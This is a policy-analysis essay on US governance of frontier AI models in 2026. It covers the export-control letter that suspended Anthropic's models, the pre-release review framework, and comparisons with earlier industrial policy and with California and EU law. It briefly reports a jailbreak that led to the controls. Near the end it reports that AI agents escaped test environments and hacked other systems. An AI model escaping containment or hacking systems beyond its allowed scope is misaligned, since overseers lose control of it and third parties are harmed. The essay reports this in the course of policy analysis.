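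The 30-day government preview comes before the company gives the model to its other trusted partners, though press accounts usually describe it as a preview before public release. The order does not limit how long those partners may have the model before the public does, so a company that goes through every stage could wait well over a month to release it publicly.

Officials also cannot use Section 3, which sets up the framework, to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, including export controls, and a third prevents anyone from using the order to sue the government. The order therefore gave companies no protection against an agency that wanted to restrict a model under another law.

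Much of the rest concerns defence against hackers. The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials could share newly discovered flaws and coordinate fixes. The Department of Homeland Security was to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The attorney general was to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

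The White House denied in a social media post that it was conducting oversight of AI models, according to the lawyers Daily, Halse and colleagues (2026) in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. They called the order the second Trump administration's most comprehensive action on AI governance so far.

### From 12 June to 8 July

Anthropic gave the government a preview of its new model shortly after Trump signed the order and worked with officials to reduce the risks, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Officials had nevertheless tried and failed to stop the release, 9to5Mac reported, citing Axios. The company offered the model as Mythos 5, its strongest cybersecurity model, and Fable 5, which had safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from misusing it.

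On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the "is-informed" letter, which required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. This included foreigners on its own staff in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore suspended both models for everyone, including Americans.

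The stated reason was a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic said Amazon researchers had reported a method that worked on Fable 5 and let it identify flaws in software. An administration official described the problem to Axios as a jailbreak of Mythos. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other companies' models.

Brian Egan, a former legal adviser to the State Department, published an analysis in Just Security on 15 June. He had to guess at the legal basis because the government had not released the letter. He wrote that the government had sent letters of this kind before, but that a ban on giving access to any foreigner anywhere was unprecedented. He added that nobody had explained why officials had picked Anthropic, which led some people to suspect a link to its dispute with the Pentagon. He thought the department could end the speculation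 by publishing guidance on the threat and on what a company must do about it.

While Anthropic negotiated, the heads of AI companies met Trump at the G7 summit in France on 17 June and discussed what an OpenAI executive called a global forum for AI standards. Foreign leaders there talked about depending less on American technology. The letter to Anthropic must have strengthened their worry about that dependence. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described other developers trying to work out how to follow the new order while the framework was still unwritten.

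On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. The department had found "appropriate safeguards" in place, according to Cybersecurity News (2026), and it exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the partners as "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers" (Fortune, 2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the version with the stronger hacking skills came back first, which makes sense if the aim was to give defenders an advantage over everyone else.

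That same day OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in a limited preview. The company said it had shown the government the model's capabilities beforehand and was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone. Accounts differ on the government's role in choosing the partners. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) describes partners "approved by the administration", while OpenAI said only that it had told the government about their participation.

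On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both Anthropic models, and users regained access the next day. According to his letter, Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, tell the government about any malicious use of the two models, and work with officials on release protocols for current and future models. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, who saw the letter, quote Lutnick's warning that the department could reimpose the licence requirement "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

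OpenAI waited a little longer. Axios reported on 8 July, twelve days after the preview of GPT-5.6 began, that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch.

### Was the directive legal?

The letter cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Egan guessed that the department had relied on a different power, which lets it control exports that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction.

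Both provisions apply only to things that export law covers, namely goods, software and technology. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item. A language model can produce such information but is not obviously such information itself, and the letter didn't identify the other item that the definition requires. Even Biden's diffusion rule had covered a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, rather than the model as such.

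The department also had to treat remote use as an export. A customer who types a question into Claude receives an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. Since 2009, the bureau's published opinions on cloud software had indicated that this kind of use was not an export. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that some members think it lacks that power now. But an unpassed bill, like the failed amendment on CHIPS Act shares, is weak evidence of what existing law means.

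The number of people affected is probably the hardest part to defend. The risk that Chinese or Russian intelligence officers might use a model justifies restrictions on China and Russia, but it much less clearly justifies a ban on a software engineer in Toronto. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner regardless of country.

The government does have a case. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for fearing foreign intelligence services, and the section on emerging technologies expressly mentions informing a company that it needs a licence. But Congress limited that power to technologies that officials have identified through a process that includes public comment, and no such process is known to have taken place for Anthropic's models.

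Anthropic negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued to cancel the directive, partly on the ground that it exceeded the department's powers. Such a case is hard to win because the 2018 Act exempts export decisions from the general statute on judicial review. A challenger has to show that officials acted entirely outside their legal authority or violated the Constitution. The department then lifted the controls within days, which probably left the court with little to decide.

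Free-market groups objected too. The Cato Institute doubted that Congress meant export law to cover AI models, and pointed out that other laboratories offered models with advanced hacking skills. It argued that if the restrictions were lawful and necessary, the government should have applied them to those models as well. According to a July headline in Fortune, a British agency concluded that OpenAI's latest model probably had weaknesses similar to the one that led to the controls on Fable, which supports Cato's comparison.

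The difference in treatment looks bad for the department, but it does not prove that officials were punishing Anthropic. Another company had complained about the model, and the controls ended after eighteen days. Officials also held back OpenAI's model two weeks later, though by request. They may have been reacting to the one jailbreak that someone reported to them. Because the department did not publish its reasons or criteria, outsiders have no good way to tell.

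Mayer Brown suggests that in future the bureau could instead publish the technical characteristics that worry it in a temporary category of its control list. Developers would then know in advance which models needed a licence, and the requirement would apply to all of them.

### The unpublished framework

The 60 days in Trump's order ran out on 1 August. Two days later a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that companies would meet officials the next day to discuss it. The official gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

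The government has good reasons to keep its hacking tests secret. Anyone who could read them would learn something about which attacks it fears, and a developer could train a model to score below the threshold. But officials could publish the review procedure without helping any hacker, including how long a review normally takes, what happens when they find a problem, and how they choose trusted partners.

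The choice of partners has worried critics most. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner imagines officials secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. He also fears that they could demand changes to a model's political content as a condition of its release. No evidence has emerged that officials have done either. But a rejected applicant may never learn why, and its application may never become public. Several senators have written to the administration to ask how the framework works.

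*Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that officials had reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by early October. The Commerce Department manages the reviews, which is surprising because the order made the NSA's director responsible for deciding which models count and listed the Commerce Department only among the agencies to consult. The department does have the testing centre and its earlier agreements with developers. It also issues export licences, so the department reviewing a company's model may also be the one that can restrict it.

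### The accord and the task force

In the government's review, officials examine a model before its release, whereas the non-binding accord that six companies signed with Trump on 29 September relies on outside auditors to check the companies. The companies remain responsible for acting on what the auditors find. AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes the result as effective self-policing.

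Officials think the promises will still have some force. Curi reports that, in their view, outside audits and direct reports to company boards carry serious consequences under securities law, which penalises companies for misleading investors. A director who has read an audit warning of a dangerous flaw can't later claim ignorance. But securities law protects investors. If an AI agent empties someone's bank account, that person would usually need a different law to get compensation. The threat of penalties is also weaker if a company promises little or hires a lenient auditor.

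On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Trump called it the "Super Intelligence Force", after the name he prefers for AI. Its members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memo against Anthropic. Scott Kupor, a Silicon Valley veteran who heads the government's personnel office, is a co-chair. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and is supposed to consult consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure operators as well as AI companies.

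The task force has 120 days, which would end in early February 2027 if the count began with Trump's announcement. Kupor suggested it might recommend dividing AI regulation among existing agencies, though he said it was too early to know. He also argued against fixed legislation. On 3 December, officials and company leaders set deadlines that make the accord more specific, but it is still not illegal for a company to miss one.

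### Why executives asked for formal rules

Many AI investors and executives had supported Trump because they expected him to leave the industry alone. In late June, after both the directive to Anthropic and OpenAI's limited launch, Politico found that some of them wanted formal rules. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group whose members include leading AI companies, told Politico that there was a "real need for a formal process". He did not want each release to depend on an improvised, one-off licence.

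Companies had practical reasons to prefer a rule, even a strict one. A developer that knows the test and the maximum wait can plan a launch, sign contracts with customers and prepare the evidence officials will want. It also knows that its competitors face the same test. In June 2026 OpenAI learned it could not launch as planned and Anthropic lost a product that customers were already using, and neither company could look up what the government required.

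Industry representatives also worried that pressing the White House for answers might bring export controls on their own models. One policy adviser who works with major AI developers told Politico that "it feels like they're walking on eggshells". That fear helps explain why a customer, rather than Anthropic, took the directive to court.

Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, gave Politico the harshest assessment. He blamed the confusion on officials who had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts they needed, and called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". He also said it had produced "an almost complete moratorium on new releases". That was an exaggeration, because GPT-5.6 reached some customers that week and the general public within two weeks.

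Constantin attributes to executives at frontier companies the view that Trump's approach did more damage than anything Biden had proposed. The PYMNTS summary of the same Politico article attributes a similar comparison to Khan, who has an obvious reason to make it. It is safer to conclude that companies wanted clear procedures than that they preferred Biden's approach. OpenAI asked for something similar in its launch announcement, a "repeatable process for future model releases". In July, a Fortune headline quoted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, on "regulation without transparent or complete rules".

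Their request was partly self-interested. Large developers can pay for lawyers and security staff, and withstand a month's delay, more easily than a new competitor can. Curi reports that Sacks and Michael worry that regulation could protect the leading companies from competition in this way.

### Is a review voluntary if an export order can follow?

Developers can legally withhold their models from the government, and there is no known case of officials punishing one for refusing a review. Formally, the government requires less of developers than it did under Biden. A BGR analysis, whose author once worked for the vice president, called the voluntary framework "a workable starting point" and noted that the order imposed no new mandatory regulations.

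Officials have undercut this account. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote in a post, reproduced in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. That phrase is hard to reconcile with the White House's denial, four weeks earlier, that it was overseeing models. Lutnick may have meant only that officials had approved the end of an export restriction, but that would not explain why OpenAI, which faced no restriction, waited for the government's agreement before its broad launch.

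Critics on both sides of politics regard the process as compulsory. Conner, at a progressive think tank, argues that no single step created a licensing system but that together the steps amount to one, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market group that had welcomed the Action Plan, calls the directive "the mandatory preclearance regime that order disclaimed". The directive was closer to a product recall than to preclearance, because Anthropic had already released its models. OpenAI's launch is the better example of preclearance, although OpenAI agreed to it at officials' request.

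The threat seems to apply more to the release than to the review. Anthropic showed officials its model but apparently refused their request to hold it back. The lesson HSF Kramer draws for other companies is that cooperation did not protect Anthropic from export controls. A company that takes part does learn early what worries the government, and can fix it before customers depend on the product. But it can hardly treat a request for delay as optional while the same department can send it a letter like the one Anthropic received.

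Anthropic now has even less choice than its competitors, because a letter puts it alone under something close to a duty to cooperate before each release. It agreed to work with officials on how it releases future models, and Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments.

Export law gives officials only limited power, however. The directive restricted foreigners' access, and it led to a complete shutdown only because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from Americans. A company that checked its users' citizenship could have kept serving Americans. The regulations also generally exclude software and technology that anyone can obtain freely, so they probably would not cover a developer that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download. That would be perverse, since nobody can recall a model once people have copied it.

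The danger was also real enough to make some use of emergency power understandable. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override. Two weeks before OpenAI's launch, Egan wrote that the government might be left with only private orders to single companies unless it was willing to consider broader safety rules.

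These events support the intervention reading more strongly than the order does. Within one month, officials influenced when two of the leading developers could offer their best models and who could use them first, a power that Biden's order gave nobody. The deregulation reading still explains why the administration had no published rule to apply when it became alarmed.

How much pressure developers feel may depend on who prevails inside the administration. Curi reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Wiles have quietly encouraged some oversight, including the model reviews, while Sacks and Michael are wary of anything that slows development. The split doesn't follow departmental lines, since Michael works for Hegseth, who wanted more barriers in May. Either group could tighten or loosen the reviews without changing a published rule. Sacks warned Trump in May that a later president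 might make voluntary testing mandatory, and Trump's own Commerce Department showed in ten days how that could happen.

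## How much of this is new?

Since at least the Civil War, American governments have steered technologies they considered strategic. A sceptic can therefore accept everything Nelson and Chen say about intervention and still doubt that much has changed. After the First World War, according to CSIS, the Navy and the Justice Department made Westinghouse, General Electric and Marconi pool their radio patents, which made it possible to create the Radio Corporation of America. In 1980 Jimmy Carter's administration guaranteed loans to the failing carmaker Chrysler in return for the right to buy its shares, and the government later made $311 million on them.

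Joel Dodge, an industrial policy specialist at Vanderbilt University, recounts the Chrysler rescue in Washington Monthly's *Trump's Industrial Policy*. He concludes that both parties have a long history of deals like Trump's, but that Trump's go further. How much further depends on which earlier deals they are compared with. Biden's programmes are the closest comparison because they dealt with the same industry only a few years ago.

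### What Biden's officials asked of chipmakers

The CHIPS Act set aside $39 billion to help companies build chip factories in the United States. Congress wrote some conditions into the law, such as a requirement to invest in training workers. The CHIPS Program Office (2023), the part of the Commerce Department that ran the scheme, added others. A company that asked for more than $150 million had to plan child care for its factory and construction workers. A company that received more than $150 million had to share with the government any returns that beat its own projections by an agreed margin. Deseret News reported that the government's share could not exceed 75 per cent of the grant.

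Companies could not spend CHIPS money on dividends or share buybacks. The office also asked applicants about their five-year buyback plans and considered any promise to limit buybacks. It could demand its money back from a company that broke its commitments.

The US Chamber of Commerce (2023) complained that applicants would treat the office's stated preferences, such as agreements with construction unions, as "de facto mandates", although the Act did not require them. Critics make much the same complaint about Trump's model reviews, which are formally voluntary.

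Biden's officials also bargained with each company. NIST's *CHIPS Incentives Program* (2023), the notice that set out the rules, states that there is "no one-size-fits-all award". Officials fixed each sum after studying the company's finances, and could ask it to change its request. The Council on Foreign Relations' *State Capitalism in America* (2025) overstates the difference when it contrasts Biden's "open, rules-based processes" with Trump's dealings with individual companies. But Biden's officials did publish 76 pages of criteria and procedures, and any eligible company could apply.

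Trump's officials kept the CHIPS Act funding but dropped most of its conditions. Intel announced that under its deal, the government would give up its rights to claw back the $2.2 billion it had already paid the company and to share in profits from that money. ChannelNews' *CHIPS Act Requirements for Intel Waived* reports that the government also waived some workforce requirements but kept the ban on using CHIPS money for dividends or buybacks.

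The government's shares in Intel were the main addition, though Biden's scheme already included a way for taxpayers to profit. It capped their return at 75 per cent of the award, so Intel's main award of roughly $7.9 billion could have returned at most $5.9 billion, and only if its factories did far better than forecast. The shares have already gained nearly three times that maximum on paper, but the government gave up some oversight in exchange. The CHIPS office had planned to require wide-ranging reports from recipients, whereas Intel says the shares carry no right to information.

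### Federal land for data centres

Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), six days before he left office. He told the Defense and Energy departments to look for at least three sites each and lease them through public competition. The tenants would build data centres powerful enough to train frontier models and have them running at full capacity by the end of 2027.

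Under the proposed terms, a tenant would pay market rent and all other costs, and find enough new clean power to match its electricity use hour by hour. It would buy some American-made chips or help to bring them into use, and plan to offer spare computing power to start-ups. It would also sign an agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute to cooperate on evaluating the national security risks of models built or run at the site. This agreement went further than the reporting duty in Biden's Order 14110, but a company could avoid it by building on private land.

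Trump revoked the order in July 2025, before any company had signed a lease on these terms. The order that replaced it, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), kept the offer of land and added possible federal financing, but dropped the terms on clean power and model evaluation.

Officials have continued to lease federal land much as Biden intended. In July 2026 the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) presented a privately funded project worth more than $100 billion on federal land at Paducah, Kentucky. The department chose the developer, Brookfield, after publicly asking for offers. The campus would use 1.8 gigawatts of power, and the project would add 2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation. Builders expect to finish in 2031. That month the department picked a company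 to negotiate a lease at Savannah River in South Carolina, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026).

Both presidents agree that other customers should not pay for a data centre's electricity. Biden made this a condition of leasing federal land, while Trump asked companies to pledge it. Trump's officials therefore require less of developers on federal land than Biden's planned to, which supports the view that the policy is deregulation.

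### Sematech

In the 1980s American chipmakers lost much of their market to Japan. Fourteen of them formed a research consortium, Sematech, in August 1987 to improve how they made chips. Intel was a member, and its co-founder Robert Noyce became Sematech's first chief executive. That December Congress authorised the Defense Department to help pay for it. The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989) put the budget at about $200 million a year, half of it from federal, state and local government.

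Congress limited what officials could do with this money. The US Code's *Cooperative Research Program* capped the public share at 50 per cent and required a yearly plan. *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992), a review by Congress's auditors at the GAO, reports that Congress also restricted the Defense Department's power to change the research programme because it wanted companies to lead it. Defense officials attended board meetings, but the government owned no part of any member.

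Sematech was still an attempt to pick winners. Its members had about 80 per cent of the country's chipmaking capacity, and the minimum fee of $1 million a year kept smaller firms out. GAO interviewed executives at ten companies that had not joined, and most said they had gained little or nothing from the research.

The auditors expected American equipment to match Japan's by the end of 1992, though Japanese factories would still make chips more cheaply. It is uncertain how much of this recovery Sematech caused. The National Academies' *Securing the Future* (2003) found only three studies of the consortium "with any claim to rigor".

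GAO also criticised the government for never deciding when its support should end. The consortium largely settled the question itself when it chose not to seek certain government funds after 1996, according to GAO's *SEMATECH Enhanced Disclosure* (1995).

Sematech is a good precedent for spending public money on chips in peacetime because of a foreign rival, but a poor one for the Intel deal. The federal government planned to contribute $500 million over Sematech's first five years, or about $1.2 billion in today's money, compared with $8.9 billion for Intel alone. Congress also approved the Sematech arrangement in advance, and no company had to give the government shares.

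### General Motors

The government's stake in General Motors was much larger than its stake in Intel. GM received more than $50 billion in aid, and the Treasury got 60.8 per cent of the company that emerged from bankruptcy, according to *The Role of TARP Assistance in the Restructuring of General Motors*, a report for Congress (Canis and Webel, 2012). Credit markets had collapsed and car sales were at their worst in decades. The government argued that more than a million people would have lost their jobs without the rescue.

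Officials also interfered more at GM than they have at Intel. In March 2009 the Obama administration forced GM's chief executive, Rick Wagoner, to resign. Until the government sold its stake, GM had to limit executive pay and could not own corporate jets. The legal basis for the rescue was also open to question. After a rescue bill for carmakers failed in the Senate, President George W. Bush used money that Congress had approved for financial institutions.

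But officials meant the government's ownership to be temporary. The 2013 edition of the same report states that owning companies "was not a goal" of the programme, and that the government tried to reduce its stakes when it could. It sold its GM shares between late 2010 and December 2013, at prices from $27.50 to $38.32, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Treasury made the last sales under trading plans it had fixed in advance. It recovered $39 billion of the $49.5 billion it had spent, according to The Columbian's *Government sells remaining stake in GM, loses $10.5B on bailout* (2013). GM's shares rose to nearly $42 soon afterwards, so a government concerned mainly with its return might have waited to sell.

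Trump's officials see ownership differently. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on creating "assets for the American people rather than debt" and says the administration measures success by share prices. The government has no known timetable for selling its Intel shares.

### "State capitalism" and China

On 11 August 2025, Ip (2025), a Wall Street Journal columnist, called Trump's approach "state capitalism with American characteristics", a play on the Chinese Communist Party's name for its own system. He meant an economy in which the state guides the decisions of nominally private companies. Others took up the comparison after the Intel deal. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute told Quartz that Intel was now a national champion "much like SMIC", China's largest chipmaker. The Republican senator Thom Tillis said he could not see how the stake fitted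 with free-market capitalism, according to Fortune (2025).

Some writers accept the resemblance and defend the policy. The American Spectator's *Trump’s Intel Holding* argues that China's companies are formidable because of state support, so it is odd to assume that such support must weaken an American company. LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism* objects from the left that the state has always been everywhere in the American economy and that politicians merely pretended otherwise.

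The state owns far more of the economy in China than in the United States. The World Bank economist Chunlin Zhang estimated that state-owned companies produced 23 to 28 per cent of China's output in 2017. In 2024 China put about $47 billion into the third round of its national chip fund, while all the American deals announced by July 2026 were worth a combined $27.7 billion. Lincicome's comparison holds in a narrower sense, because a government that owns a tenth of a company will find it hard to let that company fail.

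Chinese law also requires companies to accommodate Communist Party branches, and in state-owned firms the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. No American party has a similar role. Trump's influence is personal, and the golden share in U.S. Steel comes closest to the Chinese model. Dodge notes that Trump holds its veto while he is president, and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries hold it afterwards. Chinese state bodies hold comparable small stakes in parts of ByteDance and Alibaba, which give them a say in management. But American executives can still resist. Lip-Bu Tan kept his job at Intel after Trump told him to resign, and Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon.

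The two countries also differ in how they plan. China has published five-year plans since 1953, and its 2015 industrial strategy set targets for domestic production. Trump's Action Plan has no such targets, and his officials banned and then allowed sales of the same Nvidia chip within four months. One expert quoted by S&P Global contrasted China's "long-term, disciplined and technocratic" system with a "transactional and unpredictable" American one. "Disciplined" overstates China's record, since investigators there opened a corruption inquiry into the president of the national chip fund in 2022.

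The biggest difference is in the courts. In 1952 the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War. In 2026 it ruled that an emergency law did not authorise tariffs, and a federal judge found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic. China's chief justice publicly rejected judicial independence in 2017 as a mistaken Western idea. But American judges can only decide cases that someone brings, and companies that need the government's goodwill often don't sue. Dodge suggests that courts may have to loosen their rules on who can challenge a deal.

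Ip himself wrote that the United States had not gone as far toward state capitalism as China, or even as far as Russia, Brazil and, at times, France. The term fairly describes some of the tools, such as the golden share, but the comparison with China does not fit the whole system.

### Which features have a precedent?

The subsidies for chip factories and leases of federal land continue Biden's policies with fewer conditions. Federal ownership of company shares also predates 2025. In 1828 Congress voted to buy $1 million of stock in the Chesapeake and Ohio Canal Company, and a 2018 law lets a federal agency buy shares in projects abroad.

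Precedents are much harder to find for the government taking a large stake in a solvent American company without a crisis or a vote in Congress. Intel had lost nearly $19 billion in 2024, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025), but it was still worth more than $100 billion, and the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to buy 2 per cent of it the same week as the government's deal. Michigan Public (2025) pointed out that the country faced "no acute economic crisis or war". FPRI's *America Incorporated* (2025) calls the move from subsidies to ownership the clearest break yet with the free-market consensus. It does break with modern practice, but the canal shares are an earlier example of the government holding shares in a company.

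Charging for permission to export is the part of the policy most likely to be new, since no earlier case is known. The former trade negotiator Stephen Olson, quoted by Axios, called the 15 per cent deal "the monetization of U.S. trade policy". The government has long charged for the use of public property, such as oil under federal land and, since 1994, radio frequencies sold at auction. But Congress authorised those charges, and the chips Nvidia exports are its own property rather than the public's.

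Bargaining with one company at a time is not new. Biden's officials did it over CHIPS grants, and they also urged South Korean shipbuilders to buy American yards. Officials now do it more often outside an emergency, and they use different leverage. Under the CHIPS Act, a company accepted conditions in return for a grant, and if it refused, it would at worst get no grant. By contrast, Intel made its deal after President Trump had demanded its chief executive's resignation, and Nvidia made its deal to regain sales that the government had stopped four months earlier.

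## How does governing by deal, contract and partnership differ from governing by statute?

A developer may test a powerful model before release because it promised to, because a customer's contract requires it, because officials made testing a condition of selling the model, or because a law requires it of every such developer. The test could be the same in each case, but the arrangements differ in who sees the results, who can object to the duty and what happens if the developer breaks it.

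### One test, four legal forms

Suppose a company has trained a model that may be able to break into the software that runs power stations, and officials want to see test results before the public gets access.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing centre, gets early access to models by asking companies to sign voluntary agreements. About a month after Anthropic announced Mythos, the centre made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to California Insider's *Trump signs order seeking voluntary review of top AI models*. Such agreements take little time to make, and a company may show officials things it would never publish. But the company can withdraw, no court will order it to run a test it has skipped, and the agreement doesn't bind competitors that haven't signed one.

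A contract clause lets one customer enforce the promise. An agency could refuse to pay until it has the results. If the supplier invents them, it may face a suit under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its loss plus a penalty for each false claim. Employees who know about the fraud can start the case and keep a share of the money. Such a suit is a serious threat to a company with a $200 million Pentagon agreement, but less so to one that charges an agency $1 for a year of service. The clause may also cover only the version that the government buys, leaving the company free to sell an untested one to everyone else.

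An export order to one firm is much harder to refuse. A company that ignores one risks a criminal fine of up to $1 million, and the people responsible risk up to 20 years in prison. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 was such an order, and it limited who could use two models. Testing became part of the arrangement only later, when the company agreed to look for security risks. But a rival with an equally dangerous model has no duty until it gets its own letter.

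A statute can bind every developer whose model meets a definition, including companies that have never spoken to an official. California and the European Union each have such a statute.

### What California and the EU require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law on frontier models, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Senator Wiener's office wrote in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision* that the law followed the recommendations of a group of AI experts Newsom had convened. The law covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as Biden's reporting duty.

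Developers above that threshold with annual revenue over $500 million must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

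SB 53 legally requires a company to follow its own published plan but does not prescribe a test. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, which only the state's attorney general can sue to collect.

This gives companies a reason to write vague plans. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, notes that xAI complies with the law through a "barebones" framework that describes its practices in general terms, and that California has no realistic way to demand more. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the model did not need the safeguards. California is not known to have fined anyone under the law.

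The EU's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models must evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including tests in which people try to make them misbehave. Developers must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Most leading developers have signed a voluntary code of practice for showing that they comply. Those who signed its safety chapter normally send the European Commission a report before releasing a model. The Act still binds Meta, which refused to sign the code.

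Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, while California's maximum for a single violation would be $1 million, or 0.002 per cent of turnover. The Commission must show the company its preliminary findings and hear its answer before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

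The Commission has not announced any fines under these powers. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, so the first big case may depend on that exemption.

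| | Voluntary agreement | Contract clause | Order to one firm | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal source | Consent | Purchasing law and the supplier's consent | A power that Congress has already given an agency | A vote of the legislature |
| Whom it binds | Usually nobody, legally | The supplier and sometimes its subcontractors | The firm that receives it | Every developer that meets the definition |
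| Public notice | Optional | Often none for one contract; two public drafts for the federal AI clause of 2026 | None for an "is-informed" letter | Public bills and votes |
| Reasons given | None required | Some, mainly to bidders | Sometimes, to the firm alone | Public debate, and written reasons when regulators impose a penalty |
| Court review | Almost none | Claims by the supplier or a rival bidder | Narrow for export orders, wider if officials violate the Constitution | Challenges to the law and to each penalty |
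| Penalty | Bad publicity, or trouble with officials over something else | Lost payment, damages, exclusion from future work | Up to $1m and 20 years in prison under export law | Up to $1m a violation in California; up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15m in the EU |
| Speed | Days or weeks | About seven months for the federal AI clause | Hours | About a year for SB 53; over four years for the EU's rules on general-purpose models |
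| Survival after an election | Only if the new officials want it | Until the contract ends or the government cancels it | Until an official withdraws it | Until legislators repeal it or a higher law displaces it |

The last two columns overlap, because the letter to Anthropic was also based on a statute. Congress let the Commerce Department choose which company to restrict, whereas California's legislators wrote one threshold for everyone. Congress also exempted most export decisions from ordinary court review. A law that gives officials enough freedom can work much like a series of deals, which was Lévesque's complaint about the Canadian bill.

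### Are the newer tools unaccountable?

In the Data & Society discussion, Nelson complained that without public notice, comment periods and judicial review, government is "by fiat, by caprice". The framework for reviewing frontier models is good evidence for her point about notice. The White House gave a handful of technology companies an outline but did not publish it, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Several groups wrote to demand its release, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act, so even the attempt to open up this voluntary process depends on a statute.

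The legal scholar Jody Freeman argued in 2003, in *Extending Public Law Norms Through Privatization*, that governments could use contracts to make private firms accept public duties such as openness and fair procedure. An agency buying software to judge benefit claims could require its supplier to explain each refusal. The two public drafts of the government's AI clause showed a weakness in this argument. Contracts impose such duties only if officials ask for them, and the people who claim the benefits do not take part in the negotiations.

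Nelson's point about the courts needs the most correction. Judges did review the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic, with mixed results, because the company had lost something and was willing to sue. Courts are less likely to review a deal that both sides want, such as Nvidia's, because it usually leaves no company with a loss to sue over.

*Regulation by Deal*, Steven Davidoff and David Zaring's 2009 article on the financial crisis, describes this kind of government. Officials, many of them former investment bankers, rescued firms through a series of hurried transactions. Davidoff and Zaring found that such dealmakers use contracts to avoid some legal limits, treat negotiation as the source of their legitimacy, and care more about closing the next deal than about making it consistent with the last. The description fits the chip deals well, since the price rose from 15 to 25 per cent in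 four months and only the second deal had published rules. But the officials of 2008 could justify their haste by pointing to a collapsing banking system, and Congress soon passed a law giving them $700 billion.

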